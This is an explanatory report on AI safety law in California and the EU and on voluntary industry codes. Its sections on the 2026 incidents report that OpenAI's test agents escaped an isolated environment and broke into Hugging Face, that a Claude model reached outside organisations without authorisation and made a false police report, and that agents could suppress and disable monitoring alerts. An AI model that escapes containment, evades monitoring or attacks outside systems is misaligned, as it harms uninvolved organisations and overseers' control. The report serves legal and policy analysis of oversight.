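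OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the older Preparedness Framework, which it called "the foundation of our approach", and had given Astra its highest cybersecurity rating, "critical". OpenAI said the newer document explains how the company's practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

That reply may be adequate for cyber offence, since the system card shows how dangerous OpenAI considers Astra. It is much weaker for loss of control. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess that risk, so the older system had nothing to substitute for the missing tier. SB 53 also lists a model evading its developer's control among the ways a catastrophe could happen, so OpenAI can hardly argue that the law is unconcerned with the risk.

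The allegation is stronger than the February one because OpenAI either assigned the tiers but left these required assessments out of its transparency reports, or did not assign them and so failed to follow its framework. An outsider can check most of this by reading three public documents, without deciding what "ambiguous" wording meant or how autonomous a model is.

OpenAI was open to the charge because its promise was specific. If it had promised only to "consider" loss of control, the Midas Project would have had little to check. When a law enforces whatever a company writes, lawyers will probably advise their clients to write less. Online platforms did something similar in the EU, cutting their commitments before these became subject to audit. California limits this problem by requiring companies to address certain topics, but they can still be vague about them.

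Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said in February that SB 53 sets a low standard: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Three maximum penalties would total $3 million. Losing such a case would hurt a company like OpenAI mainly because other plaintiffs and regulators could use the court's finding that it had broken its safety promises.

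Bonta's office has not announced a case over the missing tiers either. It said at the end of September that it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law, but by then its formal investigation was about a different matter.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left an environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI disclosed the intrusion on 21 July and said it had learned of it from Hugging Face, days after it began.

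According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the state said that the event at Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, although the law seemed to be made for such an event. The event did not qualify because the law counts a developer's loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. Legislators had narrowed some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to the Assembly committee's analysis.

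Another category of reportable incident covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring. No injury is required, but there must be evidence that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, which leaves a company considerable room to conclude that it has nothing to report.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blamed the choice of a narrow law. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. Pho reports that Wiener considers this a mistake. A rule that requires reports only after injuries gives little early warning. In aviation, regulators also collect reports of near misses, because accidents are too rare and too harmful to be the only source of lessons.

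The threshold applies only to the duty to report. A large developer must still follow its framework when it tests a model internally, and must not make misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. If OpenAI's framework promised controls that the company did not maintain in July, Bonta could seek a penalty even though nobody was injured. "SB 53 did not cover the incident" is accurate about the reporting duty, which would have alerted the state, but too broad as a description of the whole law.

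### The letter and the subpoena

The first formal response came on 3 August, 13 days after OpenAI's disclosure, when the attorneys general of 15 other states wrote to Altman. All 15 are Republicans and Bonta is a Democrat, so concern about the incident came from both parties.

In its letter, sent by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), the group said OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law", including consumer protection and data privacy laws. The group told the company to preserve 11 categories of material, from records of the intrusion to employees' complaints about safeguards, and to protect whistleblowers. It also asked OpenAI to stop the kind of evaluation that had led to the incident until the company showed it could run such tests responsibly.

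The attorneys general could not order any of this by letter. Their demand to preserve evidence still had force, because a court can punish a company that destroys documents after such a warning. Their request to stop testing had no similar legal backing, and it might have done harm, since developers use these evaluations to find out how dangerous a model is before they release it.

Bonta announced a formal investigation in September. At the end of that month he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). This gave him a power that Australia's ACMA lacked when X ignored its questions, because a company that refuses to answer a subpoena risks a court order.

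Bonta alleges that OpenAI then withheld details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company" and sent him mainly public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it engaged constructively with his office. According to the state, the company did admit to him that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Bonta went to court about seven weeks after the subpoena and less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the incident. The European Commission also took about four months to open proceedings against X once the DSA applied to it. Like the Commission at that point, Bonta has only started his case, and a trial could take years.

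### What California's complaint alleges

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names OpenAI Group, the business, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. Its caption cites the Unfair Competition Law, which Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, describes as meant to stop unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. It also cites a section of the Civil Code that lets public authorities act against a public nuisance, a harm to the community as a whole.

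OpenAI's promises matter to the unfair competition claim. A practice can be fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive the public, and the attorney general does not have to prove that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. The FTC used a similar theory against Google over its statement to Safari users. The table compares the assurances that California calls misleading with what the state says happened. OpenAI has not admitted these allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

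| What OpenAI told the public, according to California | What California alleges |
|---|---|
| It tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight | In the preceding weeks it ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment |
| It monitored its models robustly | It learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it |
| Its test environments were secure enough to contain the models | The environment was flawed and exploitable, and OpenAI knew the models were dangerous |
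| It had appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately omitted or removed protections while training and experimenting |

The promise of "constant oversight" is easier to enforce than the promise of "appropriate" safeguards, because the first is a factual claim and the second is a matter of opinion. A company that misses a two-and-a-half-day attack by its own agents will struggle to defend a claim of constant oversight. OpenAI may also argue that it described its general practices truthfully and that they failed on one occasion. The state would respond by citing the other 80 failures.

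The nuisance claim does not depend on a promise. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports the state's argument that OpenAI's conduct could put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. This claim would remain even if OpenAI deleted every safety commitment from its website, whereas a deception claim could cover only statements made before the deletion. The nuisance claim is less certain, however. California courts have accepted ambitious nuisance cases before, including one in which former lead paint manufacturers had to pay to remove hazards from homes, but those hazards already existed, while much of the danger that Bonta describes lies in the future.

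SB 53 does not appear in the complaint's caption or in its opening account of the case, and press reports of the suit name only the two older laws. But a central allegation is that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to what SB 53 punishes. SB 53 could also apply indirectly through the unfair competition law, which can treat a practice as "unlawful" if it violates another statute.

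Bonta has good reasons to prefer the older laws. SB 53 provides for a penalty but not the wider remedies he wants, and its good-faith exception would give OpenAI an extra defence. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that Bonta is asking the court to stop the unfair practices, order the return of money that people and organisations lost, and impose $2,500 per violation on each defendant. At that rate, 400 violations would match one maximum penalty under SB 53. The total will depend on how the court counts violations, since a misleading statement that reached many people could count as many. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he objects to, according to Boone, and those profits could be worth far more than the penalties.

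### The 2025 agreement with the attorney general

OpenAI had made another set of promises directly to Bonta. In October 2025 he agreed not to oppose the restructuring that turned OpenAI's business into a for-profit public benefit corporation, and the company accepted conditions in a memorandum of understanding. On safety and security, its directors were to consider OpenAI's mission and not its shareholders' profits. A safety committee would keep the power to halt a release.

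A signed agreement with a public authority, such as Groupon's undertakings in Britain, is a firmer commitment than a statement on a website. Bonta alleges that OpenAI puts "growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability." If he proved this, OpenAI's conduct would be hard to reconcile with the 2025 conditions.

The complaint's opening account does not rely on the memorandum, however, and it would have been hard to base the case on it. The memorandum's conditions mostly govern who decides and what they must consider, so Bonta would have to show how directors reached their decisions as well as that a test went wrong. The power to halt a release was also of little use in July, because the escaped agents were running on models still in testing. So far, the memorandum matters mainly as background showing that OpenAI knew California's attorney general was paying attention to its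 safety practices and had accepted that he had a legitimate interest in them.

### OpenAI's defence

Smalley reports that OpenAI has responded publicly, saying California seems to have singled it out for a problem that all the leading developers have found in their own models. It says that since July it has published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the affected organisations, and strengthened the safeguards on its research systems. It has also created a framework for identifying and disclosing cases where models act against its intentions.

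There is some truth in the complaint about being singled out. In the week before Bonta sued, four nonprofit groups prepared a suit under the same unfair competition law against OpenAI and its competitors Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes unauthorised actions by Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's, including a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups cannot seek penalties under SB 53, and under the unfair competition law private plaintiffs, unlike the attorney general, must show they lost money or property.

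A company accused of misleading the public can rarely defend itself by showing that others did the same, though. If every major developer knew that it could not reliably control its models during testing, an assurance of strict control is harder to justify. The argument is stronger against the nuisance claim, because a court may ask whether OpenAI behaved unreasonably, and the practice of comparable companies is relevant to that.

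The steps OpenAI has taken since July may persuade a judge that a sweeping order is unnecessary, but they cannot make its earlier statements true. Some of its disclosures have also helped the state. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

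A developer that studies its failures and publishes them gives prosecutors more evidence than one that does not look for them. Bonta says OpenAI was not open enough, and his complaint about the subpoena, if accurate, supports him. But another company could reasonably conclude from the case that it should publish less. The suit cannot remove that incentive, but a legal duty to report loss of control, whether or not anyone was injured, would weaken it because silence would also be an offence. Legislators could have put such a duty in SB 53, but they limited the duty to cases where loss of control kills or injures someone.

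## The EU code for general-purpose AI and its first enforcement steps, 2025 to 2026

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers directly and lets them use a voluntary code, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (GPAI Code), to show that they meet those duties, whereas California can punish a developer for breaking safety rules that the developer wrote itself. The GPAI Code appeared in July 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce the duties, through its AI Office, since 2 August 2026. By 6 December the Commission had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies, but it had not announced that any developer had breached the code or the duties.

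### Three chapters and their signatories

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many different tasks. Any company that provides one can sign the code's Transparency and Copyright chapters (European Commission, 2025). The Safety and Security chapter is only for companies whose models pose "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for the large-scale harm that the most advanced models could cause. The European Commission can also classify other models as posing systemic risk, for example because they have many users (*General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, 2024).

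The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* lists the code's commitments. The Transparency chapter commits a company to documenting its model and sharing that information with businesses that build on the model and, on request, with the AI Office. The Copyright chapter commits it to adopting and following a policy for respecting EU copyright law.

The Safety and Security chapter is much longer, with ten commitments. A signatory writes a framework for managing systemic risks, identifies the risks of each model, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. It also promises to protect the model against theft and to report serious incidents. Before releasing a model, it must send the AI Office a Model Report describing the risks it found and what it did about them.

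Much of this resembles the frameworks that companies promised in Seoul, but the full Model Report goes to the regulator, and the company publishes only a summary "as necessary". The Midas Project could spot OpenAI's missing risk tiers by reading public system cards. If a company left the same analysis out of a Model Report, the AI Office might be the only outsider to know.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

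### What signing gives a company

Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, providers "may rely on" codes to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. Companies that follow one get a "presumption of conformity", which in EU product law means that authorities treat a product as lawful unless they can show otherwise. Commentaries often say that the code's signatories also enjoy this presumption, but the Act does not give it to them.

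Article 55, which sets out the extra duties for models with systemic risk, uses the same wording. The code states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A signatory can therefore cite the code to explain how it obeys the law, and the Commission can check whether that explanation is true and sufficient.

The penalties follow the same logic. Article 56, the legal basis for the code, has the AI Office monitor whether signatories achieve the code's objectives, but it contains no fine for those that fail. The fines are in Article 101. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently does any of the following:

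- infringes the relevant provisions of the Act
- ignores a formal request for information, or answers it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly
- fails to take a corrective measure that the Commission has requested
- refuses access to a model that the Commission wants to evaluate

Breaking the code is not in itself grounds for a fine, so a signatory that breaks a commitment risks one only if the same conduct also breaks the Act. Failing to analyse risks usually will break the Act, because the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* requires companies to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". Other commitments have no obvious counterpart in the law. Signatories promise to promote "a healthy risk culture", for instance, but a company that failed to do so would probably not be fined for that alone.

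A signatory mostly gains convenience, because it can follow a detailed list of steps that the Commission accepts as a suitable way to comply instead of inventing and defending its own. Christoph reports that, in its guidelines, the Commission also promises signatories more trust, while other companies can expect more requests for information and more detailed questions. These guidelines do not bind the courts. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but that the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

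### How the Commission could act on a skipped risk assessment

Suppose a signatory has promised to analyse the risk of its models escaping human control. It then releases a powerful new model without doing so and leaves the subject out of its Model Report. The company has broken the code and probably Article 55 as well.

The AI Office would normally begin with a technical compliance dialogue, an informal exchange about how a company meets its duties. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice". The office would ask why the analysis was missing, and the company could agree to do it late. If that satisfied the office, the matter might end without the public hearing about it.

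If the dialogue failed, the office could send a request for information under Article 91. A misleading or incomplete answer is grounds for a fine, so the company would then have to hand over its analysis or admit that it had none. If it did not reply, the Commission could send a further request and then fine it for failing to answer, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) explains.

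The Commission could next evaluate the model itself under Article 92 if the documents were insufficient or if its scientific panel of independent experts had raised an alert about a systemic risk. Under the detailed rules, which the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces, the Commission can demand access to the source code, the model weights and the computers on which the model runs. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators were doing. An evaluation could reveal how dangerous the model was, which the missing analysis should have established before the release.

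Article 93 then lets the Commission request that the company carry out the analysis, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The company might offer commitments of its own in place of its voluntary promise, and the Commission can make these legally binding, much as it did with TikTok's advertising commitments under the DSA.

Finally, the Commission could open proceedings to impose a fine. It would have to send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer. The maximum is 3 percent of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two figures are equal at a turnover of €500 million:

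- With a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is 3% × €10 billion = €300 million.
- With a turnover of €200 million, 3 percent would be only €6 million, so the maximum is €15 million.

Article 101 sets the same 3 percent limit for all four grounds, but some accounts of the law give other figures. Christoph mentions a lower maximum of 1 percent or €7.5 million for failures to provide information or access. *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dunya News, says fines could reach 7 percent. The Act's 7 percent maximum is for prohibited uses of AI, such as systems that manipulate people in harmful ways.

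The Commission does not have to follow these steps in order. If a model threatens serious harm to health or safety, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping the model off the market. A company also cannot escape a fine simply by stalling. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose one, and the period restarts whenever it takes a step such as requesting information, up to a normal limit of ten years.

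The Commission can impose several penalties between a conversation and a ban, as in the pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite recommend, and it controls every step.

### How the code affects the fine

Since the fine in this example would be for breaking Article 55, the company could not avoid it by leaving the code. Its commitments under the code could still affect the amount, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take account of them when it sets a fine. The article does not specify whether they should raise or lower it. A company that had kept most of its commitments could reasonably ask for a reduction, but its claim would be much weaker if it had signed to gain the regulator's trust and then ignored an important commitment.

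The Commission has to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and the promise could also help it do that. A company whose own framework said the analysis was necessary can hardly claim that it never considered doing the analysis.

A company that had not signed the code would have the same duty and face the same maximum fine. The main differences would be in how it showed compliance and how the Commission treated it.

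| | Signatory | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to assess systemic risks | Article 55 | Article 55 |
| How it shows compliance | Its record of following the code | "Alternative adequate means", which the Commission assesses |
| Routine supervision | More trust, according to the guidelines | More requests for information, and more detailed ones |
| Likely evidence of a skipped assessment | Its framework and Model Report | Whatever documents its own method produces |
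| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | The same |
| Effect of code commitments on the fine | The Commission must consider them | None to consider |

Meta, as a non-signatory, could argue that it had dealt with the risk of losing control of a model by a method that the code does not mention. A signatory could argue the same, but it would first have to explain why it had promised to use a different one. A non-signatory therefore has more freedom to defend an unusual method, but it must do more to justify it. Neither company would have much of a defence if it had not assessed the risk at all.

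xAI is in both positions. It can rely on the code for safety and security, but has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

### A year of duties without fines

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. During that year, developers had to notify the Commission when they knew they were building one of the most advanced models, and the AI Office held compliance dialogues with them. The Commission also said it would still treat signatories as acting in good faith if they did not carry out every commitment immediately. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, describes supervision during this period as "very cooperative". Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the EU, so he saw the supervision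 first-hand, but from the companies' side.

Starting gently made sense because the tests and reports were new to both sides, and the AI Office needed time to hire experts and write its procedures. But some companies did very little during the year. The Act requires every provider to publish a summary of the data it used to train a model, and Euractiv reports that many gave only basic information or none.

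The office is also small for its workload. Pisonero Hernández, a journalist for Agence Europe, reported before the powers took effect that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission can appoint outside experts to help evaluate models, but few people are both qualified to test the most advanced ones and independent of the companies that build them.

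The AI Office also gained new sources of information when its enforcement powers took effect. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure tool that people who work with a developer can use to report violations. Businesses that build on a company's model have a separate channel. These channels may matter more than they would if Model Reports were public, since an employee is well placed to notice that a report is false or incomplete.

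### The first formal requests

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Euractiv that some developers of "the most advanced" models had received questions about safety. The Commission asked how the developers prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored each model's use after release.

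The Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including developers that had not published a training-data summary or had not replied to its informal questions. Reuters later reported that the first requests to more than 30 companies concerned safety and security and that the copyright questions came afterwards, but Euractiv's account, used here, is more detailed and closer to the event. Virkkunen told Reuters in October that Chinese developers had also received requests.

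The Commission did not send the safety questions to every developer of an advanced model because, Virkkunen explained, it had already been in close dialogue with some of them. A company could therefore avoid a formal request by cooperating informally, which rewards openness and takes the regulator little effort. But outsiders cannot tell whether signatories generally received gentler treatment than non-signatories, because the Commission did not name the companies it contacted.

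The Commission made these requests quickly compared with its response in earlier cases. When Twitter filed a largely empty report under the disinformation code in 2023, the Commission could only criticise it. In 2026, within weeks of gaining the power to demand information, the Commission sent legal demands to companies that had ignored informal questions. Still, requesting information is an early step, and some of the companies were by then a year late in publishing a training-data summary.

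### The OpenAI and Anthropic inquiries

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 gave the Commission a more serious reason to use its powers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and a Claude model that Anthropic was testing reached the internet and gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations. The Commission was in talks with both companies by 1 August, the day before its powers took effect, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

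OpenAI and Anthropic both handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). That account relies on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), published on 14 October, and the Commission has not publicly explained what was missing. California's attorney general made a similar complaint about OpenAI's answers to his subpoena. If both accounts are right, companies under suspicion tend to volunteer less than investigators need, which is a strong argument for giving investigators the power to compel disclosure.

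Virkkunen did not name the two companies when she spoke in Dublin that day. She said the AI Office had begun enforcing the rules and was asking about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". A few days earlier she had told the Act's scientific panel that the security questions included whether developers ran models in environments the models could not escape. According to the European Commission, the panel had called a special meeting on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of their models. The panel's discussions could matter legally because the panel can trigger an evaluation by issuing an alert.

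Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. According to The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026), the Commission wanted more detail about the breaches, including whether they had affected any EU-based organisations. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the companies' replies.

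As of 6 December, the Commission had not formally opened proceedings against either company or found that either had broken the Act. It also had not announced that any signatory had broken the code. A breach could still have gone unannounced, because much of the evidence is in confidential reports and the AI Office can settle a problem privately in a compliance dialogue.

If the Commission opens proceedings in December or January, it will have taken four to six months from gaining its powers, somewhat longer than it took to open its DSA case against X. Signing the code did not protect OpenAI and Anthropic from formal questions once something had visibly gone wrong.

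### Whether the Act covers testing

The Commission's biggest legal difficulty is that both incidents happened during tests. Article 3(63) of the Act excludes from its definition of general-purpose models those "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide by an association of privacy professionals, notes that Article 2(8) also places such activities outside the Act's scope. On a literal reading, the Act does not yet regulate a model that escapes from a laboratory before its release. Constantin reports that lawyers raised this objection in October.

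The argument for the Commission begins with Article 55, which requires companies to assess and reduce risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its release or use. Those words would have little purpose if the article never covered what a company did before release. Developers must also notify the Commission while a model is in development. Virkkunen told Reuters that the law covers a model's whole life cycle, and Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

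One way to reconcile the two articles is to apply the duty once a company has released the model, and then ask whether the company had managed the risks of developing it. The Commission could then act over a test that went wrong if the company later sold the same model, but it would have a much weaker case if the company never released it. This reading would leave a serious gap, because a developer could keep its most dangerous model for its own use and stay outside the rules.

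The Act can still apply to a model that a company uses internally. Under recital 97, which the Commission's 2024 guidance discusses, such a model can count as placed on the market if its use is essential to a product or service the company provides to others. A model that writes much of the code for a commercial product might qualify, but one that the company is only testing for dangerous abilities probably would not.

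The Act also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the research exemption. It defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data and check compliance. An agent accidentally escaping and breaking into a real company does not fit that definition well.

OpenAI and Anthropic could also argue that the Commission cannot punish conduct from before 2 August 2026. Their duties already applied when the incidents happened, but the Commission could not yet impose fines. This defence would be weaker if the Commission found that poor risk management had continued after that date, and it would not apply to a misleading answer to one of the October requests.

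Signatories to the code promised to apply safety measures and report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which seems broad enough to cover testing. But a promise in a voluntary code cannot extend the Act's scope. If the Court of Justice eventually accepted the literal reading of the research exemption, OpenAI or Anthropic could have broken the code in a test without doing anything the Commission could fine it for.

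Heavy penalties for every failed experiment could discourage developers from testing for dangerous abilities, so there is a reasonable case for some exemption. That case is stronger for contained failures than for those that harm outsiders, because outsiders such as Hugging Face and the three organisations in Anthropic's case had not agreed to take part in the research.

### Grok and the Digital Services Act

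In January 2026, before it could enforce these duties, the Commission opened a formal inquiry into X under the DSA over Grok, the chatbot that xAI develops and X offers to its users. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that manipulated sexually explicit images, and possibly material showing child sexual abuse, had appeared on X.

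The Commission could use the DSA because X is a very large platform. It therefore did not need to decide whether xAI had kept to the GPAI Code, or wait about six months for its AI Act powers. The DSA's maximum fine, as a share of turnover, is also twice as high as under those powers. However, the DSA applies to an AI developer only through a platform or search engine that the law covers, so it would not have helped with an agent that escaped from a laboratory and broke into another company's systems.

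EU lawmakers have since addressed this kind of harm in the AI Act itself. They were already amending the Act to delay some of its other rules, and in the same package they banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company can break the law without intending that result, if it sells a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

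The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, less than a year after the Grok inquiry opened. The AI Office enforces it when the same company provides both the chatbot and the model behind it, or when the chatbot is built into a very large platform.

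## Why threats keep some promises and not others: theory and statistical studies

European car makers in 1998 and Australian technology companies in 2023 both faced a threat of legislation, but neither threat secured what the government wanted. Economists explain such failures with a bargaining model in which a company keeps a promise only while doing so costs less than complying with the law it expects to avoid. Most of the evidence from statistical studies of American factories supports a related claim, that a code works only if somebody can punish members for ignoring it. There are exceptions, and one study suggests inspections matter more than explicit threats.

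### The price of an avoided law

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, treat a voluntary agreement as a bargain between a regulator and a polluting company. If the two sides fail to agree, the legislature may or may not pass a law. The company therefore compares the certain cost of the promise with the uncertain cost of the law, and accepts the promise if:

cost of the promise ≤ chance of the law × cost of the law

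Suppose a law would cost a company $100 million and has a 40 percent chance of passing. The expected cost is $40 million, so a promise that costs up to $40 million is worth keeping. If the chance falls to 10 percent, the limit falls to $10 million. A company that made a $30 million promise when the chance was 40 percent would now save $20 million, on average, by breaking it.

The regulator makes a similar comparison for the public. If the law would be worth $150 million to society after all costs, a 40 percent chance of it is worth $60 million, and a promise worth more than that is better than waiting for the legislature. Segerson and Miceli explain in their 1997 working paper that both sides can gain because a voluntary agreement can give companies more flexibility and reduce administrative costs. But a regulator with a weak threat may have to accept a less demanding promise. They conclude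 that voluntary agreements can be good or bad for the environment, depending partly on how strong the threat is and which side has more bargaining power.

A separate penalty for breach adds a second term to the company's calculation, the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

| Situation | Expected cost of the law | Expected penalty | Most the company would pay to keep its promise |
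|---|---|---|---|
| 40% chance of the law, no penalty | $40 million | None | $40 million |
| 10% chance of the law, no penalty | $10 million | None | $10 million |
| 10% chance of the law, 60% chance of a $50 million penalty | $10 million | $30 million | $40 million |
| 10% chance of the law, certain penalty of $1 million | $10 million | $1 million | $11 million |

The last row uses the maximum penalty for one violation of California's SB 53, which hardly changes the result. The EU's AI Act can have more effect. For a large company, a 10 percent chance of a €300 million fine would add €30 million to the expected cost of a violation.

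A penalty for breach, however, does little to persuade a company to sign. If the law has a 10 percent chance of passing, a company that stays out of the code expects to lose $10 million and faces no penalty for breach. It would therefore refuse to make a promise that costs $30 million to keep, whatever the penalty for breaking it. The penalty helps when the threat of legislation weakens after the company has signed, but only if leaving the code is difficult or expensive. The platforms that cut their EU disinformation commitments in 2025, shortly before those commitments became subject to audit, behaved as this calculation predicts.

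Delay also weakens a threat. If the company expects the law in five years and discounts future costs at 8 percent a year, the law's $100 million cost is equivalent to about $68 million today. A 40 percent chance of that cost then justifies spending up to about $27 million to keep the promise. The European car makers could reasonably expect several years to pass between a missed target and the first fines, and several years did pass.

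The calculations above also assume that keeping the promise removes the threat. If the law has a 40 percent chance of passing when the company breaks its promise and a 25 percent chance when it doesn't, keeping the promise saves only $15 million. Dutch drinks makers had this problem because of the EU's bottle-collection directive.

### Sharing the burden across an industry

Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, extend the analysis to an industry that must meet a joint target or face a tax on its emissions. Each company would like the others to meet the target for it, but Dawson and Segerson find that some still have a reason to take part.

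Suppose, for example, that five equal companies would each lose $40 million under the tax, and that meeting the target costs $100 million in total, however many companies share the work. Three companies could meet it for about $33 million each, which is less than they would lose under the tax. Two would have to pay $50 million each, so they would accept the tax instead. If one of the three dropped out, it would therefore lose $40 million to the tax. All three have a reason to stay, and the other two companies avoid the tax without paying anything.

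The arrangement depends on each of the three knowing that the others will stop if it does. The car makers' agreement made this harder to know because the official reports left out individual companies' results. The threat was also less certain than in the example.

### Responsible Care and pollution

The most closely studied voluntary code is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's trade association created in 1989. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and American opinion of the whole industry had worsened during the decade. Every member of the association had to adopt the code, which contained more than 100 management practices. It called for continual reductions in waste but didn't specify an amount, so a company could arguably comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress,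 and in the first decade the association expelled nobody for falling short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with the rest of the industry using the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, and they weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They estimated each facility's normal emissions from its number of employees and line of business, then measured how far its actual emissions were above or below that estimate.

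Members improved more slowly than non-members by this measure, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies. That stricter test relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore better evidence that the code failed to speed up improvement than that it slowed it.

The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Non-members improved faster after 1989, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If so, simply comparing the two groups would understate the code's effect.

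The comparison is also difficult because companies that join a code may differ from others in ways that no database records. If a company joined because it was struggling to reduce pollution, a researcher might blame the code for problems the company already had. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tries to solve this with instrumental variables, which are facts that make a company more likely to join but should not otherwise affect pollution at the plant being studied. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join Responsible Care. Dow's plant in Louisiana would then also belong to the programme, although nothing in Louisiana had changed.

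A study of 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001 estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4 percent a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of cuts.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's method assumes that better techniques do not spread between a company's plants. If Dow used what it learned in New Jersey to clean up its Louisiana plant, the two plants would not be independent in the way the method requires. The result also changed before publication. In an earlier draft, which covered 2,735 plants, the average effect on pollution per employee was not statistically significant, and the plausible range ran from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase. The published estimate is a 15.1 percent increase. The size of the harm is uncertain, but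 neither version shows a clear benefit.

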